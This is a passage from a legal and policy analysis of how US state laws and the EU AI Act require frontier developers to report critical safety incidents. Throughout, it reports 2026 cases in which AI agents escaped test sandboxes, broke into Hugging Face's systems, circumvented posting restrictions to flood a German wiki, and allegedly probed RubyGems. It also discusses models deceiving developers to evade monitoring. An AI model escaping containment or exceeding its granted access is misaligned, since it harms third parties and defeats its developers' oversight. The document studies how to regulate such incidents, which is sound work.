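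California could still investigate without an incident report. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an inquiry into the OpenAI break-in, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that he had subpoenaed the company. But a subpoena is useful only once the state knows about an incident, and here it knew because the companies had disclosed the incident publicly.

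### Scott Wiener and the vetoed bill

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and its predecessor, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Just after the break-in, Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong but did not think the work was finished. By September he was more critical, telling Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill".

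SB 1047 defined an "artificial intelligence safety incident" as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks. The increase could come from a model acting autonomously without a user's request, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, the theft or escape of model weights, or unauthorised use of the model to cause such harm. An event could qualify even if it involved no injury or deception. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident to the attorney general.

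The Hugging Face break-in fits two of these routes well, since the agents acted on their own initiative and OpenAI's containment failed. OpenAI could still have disputed that the risk of critical harm had demonstrably increased, so Wiener's claim is plausible but not certain. SB 53 has a similar condition about increased risk, but applies it only to deception. Under SB 1047, a developer could also have had to report a model that broke out without deceiving anyone.

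SB 1047, the vetoed bill, would also have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the bill would have let the state start work on mandatory audits and on preventing this kind of loss of control. Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Newsom had said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

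### How high the threshold should be

Cal OES defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". Such a limit is reasonable because the office must review every report a developer sends, and AI laboratories constantly run tests in which models misbehave. If each failed safeguard produced a report, the serious ones would be harder to find, as the Frontier Model Forum has warned. A threshold based on injury is also easy to apply, because a company can usually find out within 15 days whether someone got hurt, but whether a model's behaviour shows a material increase in catastrophic risk may remain in dispute for months.

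The legislature also seems to have been thinking of incidents that happen after a model's release. In one of its findings in SB 53, it describes incident reporting as a way to monitor AI "post-deployment", when an injury is a natural sign that something has gone wrong. The 2026 break-ins happened during testing, when the first sign of danger is more likely to be an intrusion.

But other findings in the act support a lower threshold. The legislature named hacking and loss of control among its concerns, and wanted reports to help the government respond when models develop capabilities that "may pose a threat to the public". OpenAI's agents had shown such capabilities. If developers wait for an injury before reporting them, the state learns of them too late to prevent the first injury.

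The worry about too many reports is also weaker for intrusions than for misbehaviour in general. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. An office can review dozens of short reports from a handful of companies. Undisclosed incidents may add to that number, but they are a reason to ask for reports.

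California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, KQED notes, so the victim of an AI break-in may have to go public while the developer of the model that broke in need not tell the state anything. Requiring developers to report when their models gain unauthorised access to another company's systems would correct this imbalance without covering every escape from a sandbox, and such access is about as easy to verify as an injury.

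### Proposals to change the definition

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI became the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI proposed that developers monitor frontier models for serious incidents while the models are still in training or evaluation. These incidents would include only conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

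The monitoring requirement would fill a gap, since Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. Because the definition uses the word "could", an incident could also qualify before it caused damage. But the definition is narrow. In another incident OpenAI disclosed in July, a model escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. This would probably not qualify unless it threatened someone's confidential information. An attack that shut down a company's servers without exposing any data might not qualify either.

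OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, and some observers questioned its motives. One expert quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) suggested that new rules could protect OpenAI's lead by burdening competitors with fewer resources. OpenAI acknowledged that its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The objection is stronger against the cybersecurity requirements than against incident reports, which are short and take few resources to file.

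On 18 September, Newsom ordered the Government Operations Agency to submit recommendations by 16 November on changing the state's AI safety laws, in consultation with Cal OES and national experts (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). The agency was to consider whether to widen the definition of critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", among them those that large developers had recently reported. The order could not change the statute itself. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that the recommendations might form the basis of a special legislative session, an idea Newsom had raised that week. In late October, legislators questioned AI company executives at a committee hearing and called for "comprehensive" safeguards, according to Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive'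 slate of AI safeguards and regulations*.

Outside experts also want the state to receive more information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 10 November, treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, and in return it needs enough information to check their claims. The report recommends that California make sure "sufficient information on serious incidents" reaches the government. It also lists triage, or deciding which incident reports need attention first, among the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years. The two recommendations belong together, because a wider definition without triage would produce the overload that defenders of the present threshold fear. Michael Chen, a co-author, now works at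 Cal OES.

California published its own recommendations on 18 November. They would expand incident reporting, require companies to have verified plans for containing their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They would also replace company-written safety standards with a state baseline and let the state limit the use of AI to design its successors. The Governor's announcement does not give a new definition of a critical safety incident, so it leaves open whether a break-in without injury or data theft would count.

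California passed two AI safety laws in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, which deal with independent verification organisations and AI auditors. As the governor's office describes them, neither changes what developers must report. At the start of December, the definition of a critical safety incident was still the one Newsom had signed in 2025. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

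## New York's 72-hour deadline and the Illinois law

From 1 January 2027, Google will have to report the same kinds of event to New York as to California, but within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would also have required reports of some events that injured nobody, if they showed that a disaster had become more likely. At Governor Kathy Hochul's insistence, lawmakers later replaced the act's definition of a reportable event with California's narrower one.

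### How the definition changed

The June 2025 text, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), used the term "safety incident". This covered any known case of "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that committed what would be a crime if a human did it, without meaningful human intervention. A lesser event also counted if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" and was one of the following:

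- a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user";
- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls";
- unauthorised use of a frontier model.

These are almost the same four routes as in SB 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

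Hochul complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she first offered legislators a nearly word-for-word copy of California's SB 53. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill if they refused that text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The two sides settled on a chapter amendment, a New York practice in which the governor signs a bill in return for a second bill containing agreed changes. Hochul signed the second bill on 27 March 2026.

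That amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the June text with one that uses California's four categories. Theft of weights and loss of control now count only if they lead to "death or bodily injury", and deception of the developer only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The remaining category is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".

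The table shows how the change affects some possible events, assuming that any damage stays far below $1 billion.

| Event | June 2025 bill | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody suffers an injury | Reportable if it shows increased risk | Not reportable |
| A model breaks out of a test without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer | Reportable if it shows increased risk | Not reportable |
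| An outsider uses a model without permission and nobody suffers an injury | Reportable if it shows increased risk | Not reportable |
| A model deceives its developer to get around monitoring | Probably reportable if it shows increased risk | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to elicit deception |
| A model escapes its developer's control and causes one minor injury | Reportable if it shows increased risk | Reportable |

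Dropping weight theft from the list of reportable incidents is the hardest change to justify. Someone who has copied a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and any resulting attack may come months later. Under the June bill, New York could have learned of the theft while there was still time to prepare for an attack, but under the final Act the developer does not have to report anything until someone is hurt.

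Hochul was partly right about specificity. An AI agent that deletes a file without being asked is "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", and only the condition about increased risk would have excluded such trivial cases. Developers would have interpreted that condition in different ways. But the final Act contains an equally vague condition for deception, and the theft of a model's weights is a very specific event. Consistency with California is a better argument for the change, since a company can now assess an event once for both states. That advantage will shrink if California widens its definition, as the state's November recommendations propose, and New York does not follow.

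The final Act is broader than the June bill in a few respects. It lowers the threshold for mass casualties from 100 people to more than 50, and it requires every frontier developer to report, whereas the June bill applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. But the June bill also covered some smaller models trained on the outputs of a frontier model, if their computing cost more than $5 million. The final Act covers such models only if they exceed the usual compute threshold themselves.

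### When the 72 hours begin

Under the Act, a developer must report within 72 hours of "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or of "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The second trigger comes from the June bill, and the rewrite kept it.

If the first trigger were the only one, a company could delay its report by delaying its decision. Suppose a Gemini agent escapes from a test and disrupts a hospital's computers, injuring a patient. At noon on a Monday, a Google engineer learns this from logs and a statement from the hospital. Google's lawyers meet at noon the following Monday and conclude that the event is a critical safety incident. If the 72 hours ran only from their decision, the report would be due that Thursday. But the engineer already had facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that a reportable incident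 had occurred, so the second trigger makes the report due on the first Thursday, four days before the lawyers meet.

California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which could mean when the engineer read the logs or when the lawyers reached their conclusion. If it means the latter, Google would have 22 days from when the engineer read the logs, and more if the lawyers took longer. New York's wording largely settles this question by tying the deadline to the facts a company has, whether or not it has reached a conclusion about them.

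A company could argue, though weakly, that the word "or" lets it choose either starting point. The argument is weak because a company nearly always learns the facts before it makes a determination, so the second trigger would have almost no effect if companies could ignore it. Its basis is that the Act does not state that the earlier trigger prevails, while the section on registration uses the phrase "whichever occurs earlier" for a different deadline.

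Two other uncertainties matter more. The Act does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's, so Google could dispute whether the period began when a junior engineer read the logs or when a manager heard about them. The other uncertainty is how to apply the reasonable-belief test, which works best for facts such as an injury. If a model has deceived its developer, the company may know exactly what happened and still maintain that the facts do not show a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The second trigger prevents a company from putting off a decision, but the company can still decide in good faith that it has nothing to report.

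### Emergencies and follow-up information

When a developer finds that a critical safety incident could imminently kill or seriously injure someone, it has 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority, such as the police. As in California, this duty applies only if the event already meets the definition of a critical safety incident. It also depends on what the developer "discovers", so the stricter reasonable-belief wording applies only to the 72-hour deadline.

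The Act makes the 72-hour duty "subject to" the 24-hour rule and, like SB 53, leaves open whether the emergency notice replaces the ordinary report. If the notice does replace the report, the DFS office could miss the most dangerous incidents.

Three days should be enough to write the short report the Act requires, even if the investigation takes months. Amended reports are optional, as in California, so the office may never learn why a model injured someone.

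The DFS office can close this gap. The Act authorises it to adopt rules and to consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it finds that they would promote safety and transparency. The Act gives "post-critical safety incident information" as one example. The office could require a second report on the cause of an incident and the changes the developer has made since. It would have to do this through a rule, so the Act does not clearly entitle it to demand an explanation from Google after a particular incident.

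The examples in the Act are not exhaustive, so the office might try to require reports of near-misses, such as escapes from a test environment. Developers would probably object that lawmakers considered a definition of that kind and dropped it. A rule requiring more detail about incidents that already qualify would be much less open to that objection.

Davis Wright Tremaine expects that the department may seek a leading role in AI, as it has in cybersecurity, which it has regulated for almost a decade. But it does not appear to have adopted any rule under the RAISE Act so far. Unless it does within weeks, only the statute's requirements will apply on 1 January.

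The office is still new. Hochul announced its first full-time hire in September 2026 and said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", as Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). It is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT). On 10 November it opened an online portal where large developers must register by 1 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). To register, Google must name three contacts who will answer the office's questions. The contacts will not be public, but New York officials will know whom to call after an incident. Large developers also pay for the Act's administration, which should help the office hire people who can understand the reports.

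### Penalties, secrecy and the published framework

A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The June bill set the maximums at $10 million and $30 million and also let the attorney general seek a court order against the developer. The final Act's section on violations provides only for monetary penalties. The loss of court orders may matter more than the lower maximums, since even the higher figures would have been small for Google.

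The same penalties apply if a large developer fails to publish an adequate framework or fails to follow its own. New York's requirements for the framework are stricter than California's. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, while the RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Google can defend version 3.1 of its framework in California by arguing that the law sets no minimum level of detail, but that defence will not work in New York. If version 3.1 is still Google's only published framework on 1 January, its few scattered references to incidents will probably fall short of New York's standard, even if Google has had no incident to report.

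Incident reports are exempt from New York's public-records law. The DFS office may pass them to "other governmental entities" and must consider sending them to the attorney general. The law does not obviously limit which governments may receive them, whereas California's names the recipients as its own legislature, governor and agencies, and the federal government. New York officials also have more freedom over confidentiality, because they "may consider" risks to trade secrets and security before sharing reports, while California's must "strongly consider" them.

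*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing such reports securely among states through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help states with no reporting law. California would benefit less because it should already receive its own report of most incidents, though a New York report could arrive up to 12 days earlier if both reporting periods began at the same time.

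The public will learn little from this for some time. The office's first annual report, which will give anonymous, combined information about incidents, is due from January 2028, a year after California's.

### What Illinois adds

Illinois's own reporting duty will take effect on the same day as New York's. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen's bill became law at a signing event on 6 July 2026 (Capitol News Illinois, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same four categories of critical safety incident, so it does not require Google to report any new kind of event. Most of the categories require actual harm, and the property threshold for catastrophic risk is $1 billion. Capitol News Illinois therefore described the law too broadly when it said the duty covers incidents that "could cause harm" and gave the threshold as $1 million.

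Illinois gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that the incident has occurred. The law leaves out New York's other trigger, the company's own determination, so a company cannot argue that it may wait for one. The developer must send the report to both the state's attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The 24-hour emergency rule, the option of an amended report and the maximum penalties match New York's.

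For Google, this mostly means sending the same short report to two more offices. But the Illinois law may cover some incidents that New York's does not. The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", so it might not cover an unreleased Gemini model that Google built and tested entirely elsewhere. The Illinois reporting section has no such condition. A court might still require some connection with the state, but under the text, Google has less reason not to report to Illinois.

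The greater change comes a year later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish a framework that covers its response to critical safety incidents, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it complies with the law's requirements for that framework. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior staff with enough authority to carry out the framework. An audit could therefore reveal who handles incidents at Google, which version 3.1 of its framework leaves out. It might not reveal an unreported incident, because the auditor does not have to check compliance with the section of the law that contains the duty to report.

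Employees could fill part of that gap. The Illinois law protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report their employer to the authorities with reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law. An engineer in that role who knew that Google had missed the 72-hour deadline could report this to Illinois, and Google would not be allowed to retaliate. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

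### When a federal rule could replace a state report

New York and Illinois have also adopted California's option of letting developers follow a designated federal reporting standard instead of the state's own. A developer that chooses this option violates state law if it then fails to meet the federal standard, so federal guidance that is otherwise voluntary could become binding on that developer.

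In New York, a developer that chooses the federal option must still send the DFS office a copy of each incident report when it sends the report to the federal authorities. New York would therefore lose no reports, provided the federal standard was as strict as its own. California and Illinois do not make such copies a condition, and both allow a federal standard that does not require reports to the state. If Google chose the federal option in all three states, New York could be the only one to receive incident reports from it directly.

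Designating a federal standard is also harder in some states than in others. New York's office must adopt a regulation, and must revoke it if the standard no longer qualifies. Illinois's emergency agency must list qualifying standards on its website, but a standard qualifies only if it also requires independent audits. A company that follows a qualifying standard is exempt from the rest of the Illinois law as well as the duty to report. A federal rule with a 15-day deadline might satisfy California, but would be hard to call equivalent to the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois.

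None of the three states appears to have designated a federal standard. There is no obvious candidate, since federal law has no general duty to report AI incidents, and the New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. Google should therefore expect to report a critical safety incident in 2027 separately to Cal OES, the DFS office and the two Illinois authorities.

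## Serious incident reports to the EU AI Office

The AI Act requires Google to report serious incidents in the European Union. Article 55(1)(c), which SpringLex (2024) reproduces, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible measures to correct them. They must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act does not define "undue delay" or give a deadline in days, but the Code of Practice, which Google has signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days.

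### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to harm. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) counts four kinds of outcome:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
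- serious harm to property or the environment.

An incident counts as serious only if harm has already happened. If a model almost shuts down a power grid, the Code calls that a "near miss", and the provider doesn't have to report it on its own. But the definition covers more kinds of failure than the American state laws do. A single death can qualify even if the model never escaped anyone's control, and so can a breach of fundamental rights that causes no physical injury.

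The definition refers to AI systems, while Article 55 binds the providers of models. A model is the component that a developer trains, and a system is the finished product that contains it, such as a chatbot or a coding agent. A provider would have a weak argument if it claimed that a fault in its model is not a malfunction of a system. One of the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, applies the duty where "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident" (Future of Life Institute's copy). A model that harms someone is also nearly always running inside some system, even if only a test set-up.

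Break-ins are harder to classify because the Act's list does not mention cyberattacks. A break-in that exposes personal data might breach data-protection rules, which protect a fundamental right, and one that destroys a company's records might seriously harm its property. If a model only enters a server and views its contents, neither may apply. The Code sets a separate deadline for a "serious cybersecurity breach", which suggests that such a breach is reportable in itself. But the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions precedence over other interpretations of the same terms, so a company could argue that the deadline only speeds up reports of breaches that also cause one of the four harms on the Act's list. That reading is possible, but it fits poorly with the Code's list of deadlines, which includes a serious breach as a separate harm, alongside deaths and property damage.

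The European Commission has not resolved this. Freshfields, another law firm, points out that the Commission's 2025 draft guidance on serious incidents is only for Article 73, which covers "high-risk" AI systems. For general-purpose models, the Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The template helps companies that have decided to report, but they still have to judge for themselves whether an event is serious enough.

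### Finding and documenting incidents

Commitment 9 of the Code's chapter on safety and security sets out the procedure in four measures. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Measure 9.1 covers how companies find out about incidents. Signatories must consider monitoring methods including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, and checks of software repositories and public forums for signs of how people are using the model. They must also review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Finally, to make incidents easier to report, they must tell users, and companies that build on the model, which reporting channels exist.

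Measure 9.2 lists what the company must record and report, to the best of its knowledge. The first report must cover:

- the start and end dates of the incident;
- the harm and the people affected;
- the chain of events that led to it;
- the model involved;
- the available material on the model's part in it;
- what the company has done or plans to do;
- what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do.

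The company can provide its analysis of the root cause later, including the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. The same applies to any related pattern it found while monitoring the model, such as data on near misses. If the company doesn't yet know something, it must record that in the report. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* stresses that companies have to report what they know but don't need every answer at once.

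The short reports to California and New York do not have to explain why an incident happened, but the company should eventually tell the AI Office what caused it, which safeguards failed and how the company responded.

Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds that near misses also appear in the Code's measures on identifying risks, reassessing the company's safety framework and updating its report on a model. A signatory must therefore consider near misses, even though it does not have to report each one. The AI Office might learn of a near miss from an updated model report or from the background to a later, more serious incident, but probably not soon after it happens.

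Under Measure 9.4, a company must keep its records for at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later. According to a recital in the Code, the relevant information is often scattered, and a company may have lost or overwritten it by the time it learns of an incident. For an AI agent that takes thousands of actions in an hour, the logs may be the only evidence of what it did, so a company has to start keeping them before an incident happens.

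Commitment 9 does not specify who decides whether an event is reportable. It requires signatories to give incident reporting enough resources, and another part of the Code requires them to allocate responsibility for managing systemic risk among senior managers. A company could meet both requirements without telling the public who makes the decision.

### Deadlines

Measure 9.3 sets the deadline for the first report according to the harm.

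| Harm | First report due within | Listed in Article 3(49)? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days | Not by name |
| A person's death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | Yes |

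These are presumably calendar days, since the chapter uses "business days" elsewhere. The deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define.

A company has twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack, probably because authorities can still limit the damage from an ongoing attack or power failure, whereas it can take longer to work out whether a model contributed to a death. The Code has no equivalent of the 24-hour emergency notice in the American state laws, so a company could have 15 days to report a serious injury even if the same fault might injure someone else the next day.

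Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an updated report at least every four weeks. A final report with all nine items is due within 60 days of the resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The company will usually be the first to judge whether it has done so, and it could put off the root-cause analysis by leaving an incident open. It would then have to keep sending updates and add the missing information as it became available.

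If several similar incidents happen within the reporting period, the company may cover them all in its reports on the first one, as long as it meets the deadlines for the first. This could save the AI Office from processing nearly identical reports when one faulty test harms several people.

### Causation and the start of the deadline

A company must report harm if its model's involvement directly or indirectly led to it, or if the company suspects this "with reasonable likelihood", even without proof. The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems gives an idea of how broadly "indirectly" might be interpreted. In an example from Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, an AI system produces an incorrect medical analysis, and the patient is harmed only after a clinician acts on it. The Commission considers this reportable. The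 guidance does not govern general-purpose models, but it interprets the same definition, so the AI Office would probably take a similar view of harm caused by acting on a model's bad advice.

The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident. Suppose that an agent at an accounting firm wipes a client's records on 1 June. The developer of the underlying model reads about the loss in a newspaper on 4 June, learns on 10 June that the agent was using its model, and establishes on 30 June that the model issued the command. If the loss amounts to serious harm to property, the developer's first report is due by 25 June, 15 days after it learned of its model's involvement, even though its investigation is still under way.

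Article 73 instead requires the provider of a high-risk system to report within 15 days of when it, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the serious incident, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*. The Code's later starting point is reasonable for model developers, who may hear of an accident long before they learn that the product involved used their model.

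The Code's deadline works less well when a model attacks a third party during the developer's own test. Hugging Face detected its intruder days before OpenAI traced the attack to its models, and the Code's five days would have started only when OpenAI made that discovery. As in California, poor monitoring gives a developer more time. It is also unclear whether a strong suspicion that the model was involved starts the period. The Code mentions reasonable likelihood only for the link between the model and the harm, while the deadline depends on awareness that the model was involved. New York's law handles this better because its period starts when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred.

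### What signing the Code changes

Google's duty to report comes from the Act itself, so signing the Code affects only how the company shows compliance. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice for this until the EU has a harmonised technical standard. Providers that do not sign the Code must demonstrate compliance "through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

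A late report under the Code therefore does not automatically breach the Act; the legal test would be whether the delay was "undue". But if Google took 20 days to report a serious cyberattack, it would struggle to justify the delay after accepting a five-day deadline. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the safety chapter as the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers, so the AI Office might well judge companies that have not signed by the same deadlines.

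Two recitals in the Code are also meant to make reporting less daunting. In one, signatories recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The other requires the AI Office to treat the information it receives according to the Act's confidentiality rules. Hennis thinks the first recital removes much of the incentive to argue that a doubtful event falls below the threshold. That recital probably helps with the regulator, but it gives no immunity from lawsuits.

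### Do the duties cover models still in testing?

The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model is on the market or in service, but the exemption does not cover real-world testing. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how these rules apply when a model escapes from a test that its developer believed to be contained.

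Some lawyers read the exemption broadly. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, that the break-in likely falls outside the Act's reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers objected on the same grounds when the Commission began to question OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents.

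Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) take a middle position in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, which Lawfare published on 19 October. They argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

A duty to report is easier to defend in the Hugging Face case than it might be in others because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, was a released product available in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out. OpenAI has in effect replied by attributing the breach chiefly to an internal research model that it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Under the Code, however, a model's indirect involvement is enough, so GPT-5.6 Sol's role could trigger the duty even if the other model did most of the damage. An incident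 that involved only unreleased models would lack this connection to the EU market.

For such an incident, the text of the Act supports both sides. The recital on serious incidents mentions the "development" of a model as well as its use. Article 55 itself requires providers to assess risks that may stem from development. In Commitment 9, signatories promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which under the Code includes development before a model reaches the market. On the other side, Article 2(8) is a binding provision that limits the whole Act, and a recital cannot override it. The Code cannot override it either, because it is only a way to comply with existing duties.

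A better argument for reporting is that the exemption covers research and testing, not breaking into a stranger's servers. Risto Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, told MLex that the Act "cannot be read as creating a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. A company could answer that it had planned only a closed test, and that an accident does not turn the test into a different kind of activity. But the exemption presumably exists to spare researchers from regulation while their work affects nobody else, and that reason no longer applies once the model has harmed an outsider.

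The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing, "might constitute market placement", and that it would assess each incident separately. If a test counted as placing the model on the market, the exemption would no longer apply. This reading stretches the ordinary meaning of "market", and the Commission did not commit to it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". He said the EU would have to update the Act if the exemption does cover models that escape.

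Until the Commission or a court settles the matter, a company that relied on the exemption after an incident with an unreleased model would have a reasonable defence. But it would be taking a risk for little benefit, because it could instead file a confidential report that admits no wrongdoing.

### What OpenAI reported in 2026

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). On 31 July, a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. This conflicts with Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the OpenAI break-in from a blog post. He may not have known about the private notice, or he may have meant that the Parliament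 had not been told. OpenAI reported the break-in before the Commission had the power to fine it.

Two other incidents are less clear. In May, thousands of OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), they had permission to read the wiki but not to post on it. They got around the restrictions and left about 18,000 messages. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, after outside researchers had found it. Two days later, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI and that such reports "are not just a tick-box". He would not say when the report had arrived.

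The Next Web and Hennis understood Regnier to mean a report on the wiki. But Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki takeover, and referred readers to its coverage of the same "tick-box" remarks. Regnier may have meant the report on Hugging Face, but his published remarks are unclear on this point. If OpenAI did report the wiki takeover, it may have done more than the law required. Hennis notes that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account shows a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. It is also hard to call posts on an abandoned website serious harm to property.

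The third incident concerns RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. In September, independent security researchers wrote that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted attack. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had not filed a formal incident report.

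The known facts do not fully support Euractiv's headline, which presents this as a failure to follow EU rules. Even if the researchers are right, an attempt that caused no serious harm looks like a near miss. Euractiv acknowledges in the same article that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be, and suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. The Commission's answer shows that it distinguishes between a formal report and informal contact. A phone call to the AI Office may be useful, but it leaves the office without a written account of the dates, causes or corrective measures.

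Outsiders made both the wiki and the RubyGems incidents public. The Next Web sees this as a weakness of any system that relies on the provider to notice incidents first. The Code does ask companies to consider monitoring public forums, which should catch signs such as thousands of posts by agents on a public wiki. OpenAI has since announced an internal framework for reporting misaligned behaviour faster. The AI Office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models, according to Mätzler. Through these, it could learn of incidents that a provider misses or keeps to itself.

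### The AI Office's requests for information

The AI Office sent its formal requests of 24 August to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, MLex reports. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of, according to Constantin.

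Google very probably received one of these requests, since it provides some of the most advanced models on the EU market, but press accounts do not name it as a recipient.

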